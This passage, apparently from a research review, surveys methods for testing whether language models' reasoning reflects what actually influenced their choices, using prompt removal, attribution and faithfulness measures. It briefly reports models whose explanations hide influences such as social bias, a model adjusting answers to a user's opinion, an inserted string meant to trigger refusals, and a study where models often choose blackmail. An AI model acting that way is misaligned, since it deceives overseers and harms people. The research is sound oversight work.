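The researchers tested four models on all eight combinations of these sections. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was right 47% of the time with none of the three sections, 77% with only past choices, 72% with all three, and 44% with all but past choices.

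Each section was present in four of the eight prompts and absent from the other four. The difference in average accuracy between these two groups gives the section's overall effect, in percentage points:

| Model | Past choices | Socio-demographics | Attitude statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +5 | −1 | −8 |
| Mistral (7B) | +9 | +1 | −7 |
| GPT-3.5 | +11 | +3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +28 | 0 | −4 |

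Past choices helped every model, and DeepSeek-R1 by far the most. Socio-demographic details made little difference to accuracy, and attitude statements reduced it.

However, a change in accuracy doesn't measure how often a model relies on a prompt section. If the socio-demographic details had corrected 50 predictions and spoiled 50 others, accuracy would have stayed the same, even though the model had relied on them 100 times. Adding the attitude statements to an otherwise bare prompt reduced Mistral's accuracy from 41% to 27%, which is worse than guessing, and moved its mix of answers much further from the mix in the survey. Mistral evidently relied on the statements, even though they made its predictions less accurate.

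Wang and colleagues also had the models list the factors they had ignored. When the prompt contained all three sections, the three models not trained to reason listed past choices as ignored more often than either of the other sections. Yet removing past choices from the full prompt reduced these models' accuracy by 4 to 9 points. The models must therefore have used past choices for at least some participants, though they may have ignored them for others.

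The study kept the attributes of the options in the prompt but removed the explanations of what they were, such as how a heat pump works. No model's accuracy fell. The researchers concluded that the models already understood these terms.

### Other people's ratings and personas in film reviews

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, tested a history and a persona in a two-by-two design. In each simulation, 100 agents rated the same film from 1 to 10, one after another. The history was the average of earlier agents' ratings, whereas the commuter's history listed her own trips. The persona described an agent's occupation, interests and background. The researchers used films released after 12 January 2025 so that the models would not know them from training.

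The results for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-8B-Instruct followed the same pattern:

| | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| **With the average rating** | Ratings differed at first, then one side gained a lead and the agents converged | Early ratings set the direction, and almost all later agents followed |
| **Without the average rating** | Ratings stayed diverse, with no lasting majority | Ratings were nearly identical and usually positive |

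The personas clearly affected the ratings. Without personas or a history, every agent received the same prompt, and the model gave almost the same rating each time. With personas but still no history, the prompts differed only in the persona, and the ratings spread out.

The history also had a strong effect, but that effect is harder to interpret because each rating changes the next agent's prompt. A small influence on each agent could build up into a large majority. The study mostly reports distributions of statistics for the whole sequence, so it does not show how far the average moved an individual rating.

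The effect of the history may also depend on the persona. Zhong and colleagues computed the TF-IDF similarity between each persona and the film's description. When the similarity was higher, the agent's rating tended to be closer to the average of earlier ratings. They interpreted this as a sign that agents conform more when the film suits their persona. Alternatively, agents may rate a film that suits their persona highly anyway, and the average may already be high.

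### Personas in a trading simulation

Personas had large effects in *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models trade a single stock over 102 days. Four models received the daily price, news and company filings, along with the result of the previous day's decision, and chose each day whether to buy, hold or sell. In some runs the prompt described the trader as overconfident, loss-averse or prone to following the herd, while in others it said only that the model was a stock trading agent.

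Four models, two stocks and three personas gave 24 comparisons between a persona and no persona. The actions differed significantly in all 24, and the resulting returns in 21. Adding a persona increased disagreement in daily actions by 8 to 98 percentage points beyond the normal variation between runs of the same prompt.

Much of the change was in the expected direction. GPT-5.4-mini bought or sold Apple stock on 10% of days without a persona and on 61% of days with an overconfident trader persona. The herding persona made all four models follow recent price movements more often, by 32 to 67 points.

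The loss-averse persona also changed the models' actions, but not clearly in the intended way. The researchers expected it to make models hold more often after a loss than after a gain. This tendency was stronger than in the runs without a persona in only two of eight cases, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Removing a persona can therefore show that a model relied on the description, but not that it behaved as described.

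Some models also repeated a single action when given a persona. Given the persona of an overconfident trader, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought Tesla stock on all 102 days in each of five runs. Without the persona, it bought on only 24% of days and sold on 53%. With the persona, its actions never varied with the news, so changing the news would probably have had no effect. One section of a prompt can therefore determine how much a model relies on another.

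Swapping one persona for another changes the wording as well as the meaning. To separate the two, Wang, Jiang and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of each persona. Behaviour differed more between personas than between paraphrases of the same persona in 15 of 16 comparisons, including all eight that concerned actions. The differences also appeared with a biotechnology stock and in a later period when Apple's price rose instead of falling.

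### Why the studies disagree about profiles

In the heating study, a profile made up of demographic details made little difference to accuracy, but personas had large effects on film ratings and trading. Part of the reason is probably that the trader descriptions are close to instructions, while a household's income and education do not indicate which boiler it should choose. The overconfident trader has "a strong tendency to overtrade", and the herding trader feels compelled to buy when prices rise.

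The effect of removing a section also depends on what else is in the prompt. A participant's five earlier heating choices reveal a lot about that person's preferences, so demographic details may add little. The trading prompt has no comparable record of what the persona would do. Without the persona, GPT-5.4-mini held Apple stock on 90% of days, so adding a persona could change many of its decisions.

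The film and trading studies measured changes in what the models did, while the heating study measured whether predictions were correct. The attitude statements in the heating study show that a profile can change the answers considerably without improving them.

The commuter's profile lies between these extremes. "Watches her spending" is directly relevant to the fare, but "teacher" and "45 years old" do not clearly favour either option. An effect of 0.02 is plausible when the prompt also contains a history of late buses, but the profile could matter much more if the researcher removed that history first.

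### ContextCite

Removing sections one at a time doesn't show which sentences in a section matter. ContextCite estimates this for many sentences at once:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Create a number of shortened versions, for example 32, by keeping or removing each sentence at random with equal probability.
3. For each version, compute the probability that the model would give its original response. This does not require generating any new text.
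4. Convert each probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Unlike probabilities, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them better suited to a linear model.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.
6. Treat each sentence's weight in the model as its influence on the response.

The linear model is

log-odds of the response ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

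where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, and it means that the method needs far fewer versions than there are sentences. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences about Antarctica, of which two were mainly responsible for the response.

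The linear model assumes that the effects of removing different sections add up. In the commuter example, the log-odds of choosing the train are 1.39 with the full prompt. Removing the profile, the history or the option attributes on its own lowers them by 0.12, 1.59 and 0.98 respectively. If these effects add up, removing all three sections would give a 0.21 probability of choosing the train. But a model told only that the options are a bus and a train might well pick each about half the time. In that case, the sections interact, and adding up their separate effects gives the wrong probability.

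When a prompt has only three sections, a researcher can avoid this assumption by testing all eight combinations, as the heating study did. Random removal is more useful for a history with dozens of entries, where testing every combination would be impractical.

#### Comparison with embedding similarity

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with other methods. One was embedding similarity, which computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each response sentence and each context sentence. The others removed one sentence at a time, summed the model's attention to each sentence, or used gradients, which measure how sensitive the response is to small changes in the input.

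The ContextCite paper tested each method by removing the one, three or five sentences it ranked highest and measuring how much the probability of the response fell. It also checked how well each method predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. Across two question-answering datasets, one summarisation dataset and two models, ContextCite using 32 versions of the context consistently matched or outperformed every baseline, including embedding similarity. These tests favour methods based on removal, but they are the right tests for measuring reliance.

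A prompt section can influence a response that does not resemble it. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake in New York after researchers inserted a string of characters designed to cause a refusal. However, ContextCite ranked a different sentence highest, one describing a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, and the model also refused without the inserted string. The refusal has almost nothing in common with that sentence, so a similarity score would probably miss the connection.

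Measuring similarity takes little computation, whereas ContextCite takes about 32 times as much as generating the response. But *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) greatly reduced the computation needed for one-at-a-time removal. It reused earlier computations, removed whole paragraphs before testing individual sentences, and used a small model to estimate a larger model's scores. An 8-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

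Together, these shortcuts made removal more than 300 times faster. They also approximated the scores from full removal better than embedding similarity did, sometimes with less computation. However, the method needs access to the probabilities that the model, or at least a similar one, assigns to a given response.

### What removal can miss

Removal can underestimate a section's influence when other parts of the prompt contain the same information. Suppose the commuter's profile also mentions that she is tired of late buses. Deleting only the profile or only the history might barely change the choice, because the other still mentions the delays. A researcher can detect this by deleting both. As a more general check, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few of the shortened prompts and testing whether the linear model correctly predicts their results.

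The same problem can arise within a section. Liu and colleagues found that the effect of removing a paragraph was close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time, with a correlation of 0.97. But they tested this on questions that require facts from several documents, where the sentences probably overlap little. The commuter's history has three late trips. Deleting one leaves two, which may be enough to make the bus look unreliable, so the separate effects could add up to much less than 0.35.

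Removal also gives a low score to information that the model learned in training. For example, deleting the profile's sentence about buses getting stuck in traffic may not change the answer. The low score is correct, since the answer doesn't rely on that sentence.

For reasoning text, the biggest problem is that a prompt section can influence a statement through earlier statements. Suppose a model reads that someone was born in 1990 and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite computes the probability of the second sentence with the first still in place. Removing the birth year from the context may have little effect on that probability, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence.

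The model writes a paragraph of reasoning before its final answer to the commuter. If that paragraph says that the buses are often late, deleting the history but keeping the reasoning may hardly affect the probability of the final word "train". ContextCite could then give the history a score near zero, even though deleting it changes the probability of choosing the train by 0.35 when the model writes new reasoning.

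Scoring the reasoning and the answer together does not fully solve this, because the reasoning is much longer than the answer and the score would mostly reflect which sections influenced the wording of the reasoning. The researcher has to let the model reason again to measure the total effect on the choice.

### Removing parts of the reasoning

Researchers can also remove sentences from the reasoning itself to find out which ones the answer depends on. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this with small models that answered questions about news articles. Another model checked whether the article supported each sentence of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the article supported every sentence in only 6% of the reasoning texts. It supported all of the sentences most relevant to the answer in 39%.

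Some of this increase is automatic, because a shorter list of sentences is less likely to include an unsupported one. But the increase also means that in many reasoning texts, the only unsupported sentences mattered little for the answer. A similarity score for the whole text gives these sentences the same weight as the rest.

AttriCoT combines the removal of prompt sentences and reasoning steps. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the prompt, the reasoning and the answer into units, such as sentences. The basic version removes one unit at a time and computes how much the probability of each later unit changes. It then fits a linear model for each unit of the output:

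average log-probability of output unit t ≈ c + Σ αₛ × (prompt unit s is present) + Σ βᵣ × (earlier output unit r is present)

The weights α measure the influence of the prompt units, and β the influence of earlier output units. AttriCoT therefore maps which parts of the text influence which later parts. For the commuter, the map might show that the history strongly influences the sentence about late buses, and that this sentence strongly influences the choice of the train. The researcher would then see that the history is linked to the answer through that sentence, even if it had almost no direct influence on the answer.

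Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic questions. They removed the units that each method ranked as most influential and measured how much the probability of the later text fell. AttriCoT did better than an existing masking method in 19 of the 20 model-dataset pairs, and much better than asking a language model to rank the units. They did not compare it with embedding similarity.

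The method keeps the rest of the text fixed, so it does not show what the model would have written without a given sentence. It explains one reasoning text, while section removal measures how the choice changes across all the texts the model might write. It also changes only the text, unlike activation patching, which changes the model's activations.

#### Returning to the prompt

AttriCoT also suggests that a model's reliance on its prompt varies over the course of its output. For each output unit, AttriCoT compared the average influence of the prompt units with the average influence of all earlier units. The prompt was relatively influential at the start, when models often restate the problem. Its relative influence then fell until roughly 20–40% of the way through the output, before rising to a peak about 50–80% of the way through. The peak tended to come later for harder problems.

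Wei and colleagues suggest that a model goes back to the question to check its answer after finding one, but they have not yet confirmed this. Another explanation is partly mathematical. As the reasoning gets longer, the average influence of all earlier units includes a growing number of distant steps. If those steps have little influence, the average falls, and the prompt looks relatively more important even if its influence stays the same.

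If models return to the prompt in this way when they simulate choices, a mention of the late buses just before the choice could be better evidence of reliance than one in an opening summary. The researcher could check that the mention isn't just a justification by removing it, letting the model continue from that point, and seeing whether it still picks the train.

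## Comparing stated influence with measured influence

Removing a section of the prompt measures how much it influenced the model's choice, which can be compared with the influence that the reasoning text implies. Several research groups have measured both for the same questions and calculated how well they agree. Some of these groups studied explanations that a model writes after its answer, so their results may not fully apply to a chain of thought. A researcher can judge a similarity score between the reasoning text and a prompt section in the same way, by checking how well it agrees with the measured influence of that section.

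### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into a question until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words. In one example, the model had to compare a description of a musician in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered "neutral", meaning that the description neither confirmed the sentence nor ruled it out. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person." They counted this explanation as unfaithful because it didn't mention the colour.

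They tested four kinds of small model on three datasets, inserting both random words and words from a trained editing model. They found an inserted word that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for up to 37% of questions on sentence pairs like the one above, up to 52% when the model had to pick which of two sentences violated common sense, and up to 59% on multiple-choice questions. These rates depend on how many words the researchers tried, so they don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by making the model focus on a different part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues expected this to be rare but did not check.

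They also tested whether the stated reasons were enough to produce the answer. They built a new input from the explanation alone and ran the model on it. On the common-sense sentences, the answer changed in up to 40% of cases. In the commuter example, a similar test would replace the history with the stated reason, that the buses are often late, and check whether the model still picks the train.

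### Explanations that mention everything

An explanation that repeats the whole question always contains the inserted word, so it can never fail the insertion test. To fix this, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, tested whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that made little difference. For each inserted word, they calculated

effect = ½ × Σ |P(answer after) − P(answer before)|

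where the sum runs over the possible answers. With only two options, this is the change in the probability of either one, so deleting the commuter's history has an effect of 0.35. The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the effect of a word and whether the explanation mentions it.

The two tests gave different pictures of Llama 2 70B:

| Dataset | Influential words that the explanation left out | Correlation between effect and mention |
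|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| Common-sense multiple choice | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Sentences that violate common sense | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The multiple-choice explanations left out the fewest influential words, but they had the lowest correlation. Siegel and colleagues suggest that these explanations were wordy and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words mattered. Raw coverage has the same weakness, since reasoning that repeats the whole prompt gets a perfect score for every section.

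Correlation has a weakness of its own, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, found in a study of 75 models. If a researcher records only whether each insertion changed the answer, the correlation is

φ = √k × (h − f) / √((h × k + f) × ((1 − h) × k + 1 − f))

where h is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, f is the share of other words that they mention, and k is the number of influential words divided by the number of others. Suppose h is 80% and f is 20%. If half of the words are influential, the correlation is 0.60. If only 1.4% are, as with one model and dataset in the study, the correlation falls to 0.17, although the explanations are just as informative.

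To avoid this problem, the researchers asked models for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plotted h against f. The area under this curve doesn't depend on how common influential words are. It is 0.5 when mentions carry no information about influence, and 1 when they perfectly separate influential words from the rest.

Larger models within a family scored higher on this measure. But the questions tested common sense, so there was little reason for a model's explanation to omit what influenced its answer. Siegel and colleagues warn that the scores could overstate faithfulness when people would disapprove of the real reasons.

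### Causal concept faithfulness

Random adjectives are a poor substitute for a role profile or a history. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested facts that were already in the question. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the *concepts* in the question, such as the ages or incomes of the people it describes, and assigns each to a category.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question to remove one concept, or to change its value, while keeping everything else the same.
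3. The model under test answers the original question and each rewritten version 50 times, with reasoning.
4. The researchers estimate how far each change shifts the answers. This is the concept's *causal effect*.
5. GPT-4o judges whether each explanation implies that the concept influenced the answer. The share that do is the *explanation-implied effect*.

For a question x and a concept C, the causal effect is

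CE(x, C) = average over changed versions x′ of Σ P(y | x′) × log(P(y | x′) / P(y | x))

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the change makes no difference, and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. When deleting the commuter's history lowers the probability of the train from 0.80 to 0.45, the causal effect is about 0.30. For the profile, which lowers it only to 0.78, the effect is about 0.001.

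The explanation-implied effect is

EE(x, C) = average over the original and changed versions of P(the explanation implies that C mattered)

*Causal concept faithfulness* is the correlation between stated and measured influence across all the concepts in a question. It is high when explanations often cite the concepts with large effects and rarely cite the others.

A question usually has only a few concepts, so the correlation for a single question is unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that pools information across questions. They assumed that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, and that a language model is about equally faithful on similar questions.

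They tested three models on 30 questions from each of two datasets. One contains ambiguous questions about two people, which other researchers had designed to reveal social bias. The other contains medical licensing questions about a patient. The table gives the average faithfulness score, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
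| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model scored highest on both datasets, the opposite of the trend with size that Siegel and colleagues found. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, though. The bias questions also differ from common-sense questions because they involve influences that a model may have learned not to mention.

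#### A hidden influence

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, or that this is undetermined. GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined", and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. His behaviour was just as ambiguous as before, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the model choosing "undetermined". Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training.

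| Concept | Causal effect on GPT-4o | Explanations implying that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0% |

A similarity score would probably also rank the men's tasks first, because every explanation discussed them. The correlation between the two columns is −0.50. With pooling, Matton and colleagues estimated −0.34, but the 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28. One question with three concepts is too little data for a precise score, even with 50 answers to each version.

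In a medical question, a young woman had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had a causal effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32.

The average score doesn't show which influences the explanations hide. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the bias questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training. The method also depends on GPT-4o, which sometimes made mistakes. It can fail when concepts are correlated, much as removing sections can fail when two of them contain the same information.

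### CC-SHAP and the self-consistency objection

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) proposed CC-SHAP, a measure that compares the parts of the input that contribute to the answer with the parts that contribute to the explanation. It doesn't require anyone to judge what the explanation mentions.

It measures contributions with Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of an input token is the average change in the probability of the output when that token is added to different subsets of the other input tokens. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method samples some at random. It then converts the values into shares:

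share of token j = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

where φⱼ is the Shapley value of token j and the sum runs over all the input tokens. The explanation has many tokens, so the method calculates the shares for each of them and takes the average. Finally,

CC-SHAP = cosine(shares for the answer, average shares for the explanation)

The CC-SHAP score is 1 if the input tokens contribute to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions, and negative if they tend to push the two in opposite directions. For the commuter, the score would be high if the history contributed most to both the reasoning and the choice of the train. It could also be high if the model dismissed the late buses in its reasoning but chose the train because of them, since CC-SHAP doesn't account for what the explanation says about the input.

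Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and the earlier tests measure *self-consistency*, which is whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. Consistency with the model's behaviour is necessary for an explanation to be faithful but not sufficient, because the model might compute its answers and its explanations by separate mechanisms that happen to produce matching outputs. Only examining the model's internals could rule this out, and even then it's unclear how much the two mechanisms would have to share for the explanation to count as faithful.

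They also ran the tests on the same 11 models and five tasks to show how much the results differ. On one task, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. Edits hardly changed the answers of GPT-2, a much weaker model, so it scored close to 100% on tests that require the answer to stay the same and close to 0% on tests that require it to change.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Consistent outputs are not enough to show that the reasoning describes how the model reached its choice. But reliance is a matter of behaviour, so a researcher can test, without looking inside the model, whether similarity indicates reliance.

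Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat self-consistency as a goal in itself and argue that developers should train models to behave consistently across related inputs. They count faithful self-description, where a model's account of its behaviour matches what it does, as one case of this.

#### Testing the tests

Faithfulness measures are hard to check because nobody knows the true reasons behind an ordinary answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) avoids this problem by making models treat false statements as true. One version of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the first version, a good measure should score the explanation that cites Berlin higher than the one that cites London.

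Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures, including CC-SHAP and random word insertion, on four tasks. All seven often failed to beat random guessing. Measures that produce a graded score did better than those that produce only a pass or fail. This is a reason to validate a similarity score against the size of each removal effect as well as whether the most likely choice changed.

### Training models to state what influenced them

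The simplest comparison is to ask a model what would change its answer, make that change and see whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often proposed edits that changed their own answers, and that the correlation between size and success was 0.87. The commuter model might predict that it would pick the bus if the last five trips had been punctual, and the researcher could then test this. However, the model could predict this correctly without any insight into itself, because most people would expect punctual buses to make the bus more attractive. Researchers have also used such comparisons to train models.

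Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two models with eight billion parameters. They inserted either a random word or a suggestion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Each model received a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so always mentioning them earned no more reward than never mentioning them.

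The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but their explanations still didn't mention the influence.

Cheah and colleagues checked whether their reward had just taught the models to copy the prompt. They calculated the share of each explanation's words that also occurred in the prompt. Among explanations that correctly mentioned an insertion, this share did not increase significantly. The explanations had become more informative about influence without becoming noticeably more similar to the prompt. However, before training, the researchers had determined which insertions were influential, and the models' decisions may have changed since. The models also wrote these explanations after their answers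 were fixed.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They added a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and gave the model's reasoning and answer to a second model, the simulator, which had to predict what the first model would answer without the cue. They used reasoning that led to a correct prediction as a good training example. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence.

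From GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning before training, the simulator detected 12% of the influenced answers on a set of sentence pairs. After training, the simulator detected 87%, with false alarms in less than 3% of the other cases. In one example, the trained model's reasoning contains an argument that eating a husband's last donut was wrong, followed by a statement that the model will adjust its answer to the user's opinion.

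The training worked much less well for other kinds of change:

- When another model wrote more varied changes, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely one, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, this was because the answers had become more predictable, not because the reasoning had improved.
- For cues that argued against an option, a score combining detections and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%. For cues in favour of an option, it rose from 34% to 72%.
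- Training on cues did not improve results on the more varied changes, or the reverse.

The result for cues against an option is relevant to the commuter's case, because the late buses are evidence against taking the bus. But those cues explicitly labeled an option as incorrect, so the result may not hold for a travel record.

If developers adopt such training, a model's mention of an input will become better evidence that it relied on that input, at least for the kinds of input used in the training. A similarity score could then work for some models but not others, so researchers should validate it for each model.

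### Validating a similarity score

To validate a similarity score, a researcher can put it in the place of the explanation-implied effect and correlate it with the removal effects. With the invented numbers for the commuter, the result is:

| Section | Raw coverage | Corrected coverage | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role profile | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| History | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Options | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
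| **Correlation with the removal effect** | **−0.02** | **0.84** | |

Corrected coverage is coverage minus the mismatched baseline. Its three values differ from their average by −0.033, 0.067 and −0.033. The three removal effects differ from their average by −0.17, 0.16 and 0.01. The products of the paired differences sum to 0.016. Dividing this by √(0.0067 × 0.0546), where the two numbers are the sums of the squared differences, gives the correlation of 0.84.

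In this invented example, raw coverage barely predicts the removal effects, while corrected coverage appears to predict them well. Three sections would be too few to prove either pattern, even with real data. Two unrelated sets of three random numbers have a correlation of 0.84 or more about 18% of the time. The usual formula for a confidence interval also fails with three points, because it divides by √(n − 3), which is zero.

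The result also depends on the baseline. If the mismatched runs had offered a bicycle and a taxi, the corrected coverage of the options would have been 0.50, and the correlation would have dropped to 0.26. The baseline should therefore change the same parts of the prompt as the removal test. If the test blanks the fares and journey times but keeps the names "bus" and "train", the mismatched runs should also change only the fares and times.

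#### A real test

A real test needs hundreds of prompts, with profiles, histories and options combined at random. For each prompt, the researcher runs the full version and the changed versions many times, generating new reasoning each time, and records how much the probability of the choice changes. The similarity scores come from the runs with the full prompt.

The researcher should use some of the prompts to settle every detail of the score, such as the word list, the embedding model and the baseline, and then test the score on the rest. Otherwise, one of many possible versions may fit the data by luck. The three sections of one prompt share the same runs, so the researcher should compute the confidence interval by resampling whole prompts. Siegel and colleagues similarly resampled whole questions with all their insertions.

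Several things could make a useless score look good, or a good score look useless:

- *The type of section.* Suppose histories usually have both high scores and large effects. The score will then correlate with the effects across all sections, even if it can't distinguish an influential history from one that the model ignored. The researcher should also calculate the correlation for histories alone, and likewise for profiles and options.
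- *Noise in the effects.* With 100 runs of each version, a section with no effect will still appear to shift the probability by about 0.05 on average. Running the unchanged prompt a second time shows how large a shift chance alone produces.
- *The correction itself.* Removing one distortion can expose another, as Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, discovered. They studied a measure that treats reasoning as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer without it. Weak models scored badly, largely because they favoured certain answer letters. When the researchers corrected for this habit, the measure became closely related to accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation, compared with 2.5% before. They concluded that it may not measure faithfulness at all. A corrected similarity score could likewise turn out to measure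 something else, such as how unusual a section's vocabulary is.

#### Passing and failing

The researcher should decide what counts as success before seeing the results. A reasonable standard would be that, on the held-out prompts, the score meets all of these conditions:

- Within each type of section, its correlation with the removal effect is clearly above a chosen minimum, such as 0.3.
- It identifies the most influential section more often than a rule that always names the same one.
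- It predicts the effects better than raw coverage or the length of the section does.
- It still works when the prompt tells the model to begin by summarising every section.

Suppose the test uses 200 held-out prompts and finds a correlation of 0.50 for histories. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.60, so the score meets the first condition. A correlation of 0.30 would have an interval from 0.17 to 0.42, which would be evidence of some relationship but not enough to tell whether the score reaches the minimum. The score fails if the whole interval lies below 0.3 or if a simple rule does just as well.

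If influential sections are rare, the researcher should also report how often the score ranks an influential section above one that made no difference, because this figure, unlike the correlation, doesn't depend on how common influential sections are. A passing result applies only to the model, kind of prompt and kind of change tested. Even within those limits, a correlation of 0.50 leaves three quarters of the variation in the effects unexplained, so the score would be more useful for comparing large groups of runs than for explaining a single choice.

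Three published studies contain parts of this test, but none tests whether the similarity between reasoning and a prompt section predicts how much removing that section affects the model's choice. ContextCite compared embedding similarity with the effects of removal, but for responses to documents, not for reasoning that leads to a choice. Matton and colleagues measured the effects of removing or changing information, but had a language model judge the explanations instead of scoring their similarity to the prompt. Cheah and colleagues calculated both influence and word overlap, but used the overlap only to check for copying.

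## Whether inputs reach the answer through the reasoning text

A similarity score could pass the validation test in the previous section even if the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Suppose a history of late buses makes the model write about late buses and, separately, makes it choose the train. The score would then correlate with the removal effects, but if a researcher deleted the sentence about late buses from the reasoning, the model would still choose the train.

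Such a score would be good enough for guessing which section the choice relied on. But it could become unreliable, because a new instruction or further training could change what the model writes without changing how it chooses. Anyone who reads the reasoning to catch a bad decision, or edits it to correct one, also needs the model to use that text to reach its answer.

### Direct and indirect effects

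Mediation analysis separates the two routes by pairing a prompt with reasoning that the model wrote for a different prompt. Let p(prompt, reasoning) be the average probability of the train. The first entry is "with" if the prompt contains the history, and the second is "with" if the model had the history when it wrote the reasoning. Then

total effect = p(with, with) − p(without, without)

natural direct effect = p(with, without) − p(without, without)

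natural indirect effect = p(without, with) − p(without, without)

The direct effect is what the history does when the reasoning stays as it would have been without it. The indirect effect is what the reasoning does when the history itself is gone. With invented numbers for the commuter:

| | Reasoning written without the history | Reasoning written with the history |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the history** | 0.45 | 0.65 |
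| **Prompt with the history** | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The total effect is 0.35, as in the removal test. The direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.20. The remaining 0.05 comes from the two routes combined, because reasoning about late buses raises the probability by 0.25 when the prompt confirms the delays but by only 0.20 when it doesn't.

Two of the four cells contain combinations that would rarely occur naturally, such as reasoning that cites late buses when the prompt lists none. The model may give such text less weight. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of intervention in a scenario where models often decide to blackmail someone, by inserting sentences into the reasoning that might discourage it. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other runs changed the blackmail rate little, while sentences with similar meaning that the model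 itself produced when resampled from that point had much larger effects. Pasting in reasoning from another prompt may therefore understate the indirect effect, although a complete text is probably less disruptive than a single foreign sentence.

### Hints that act through text that never mentions them

Zaman and Srivastava estimated both effects in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions from three datasets and added one of three hints, each pointing to an option the model hadn't chosen before. Two of the hints, a professor's opinion and metadata tags, resembled those in Young's twelve-model study. The third used black squares to mark the correct options in four worked examples and the suggested option in the new question.

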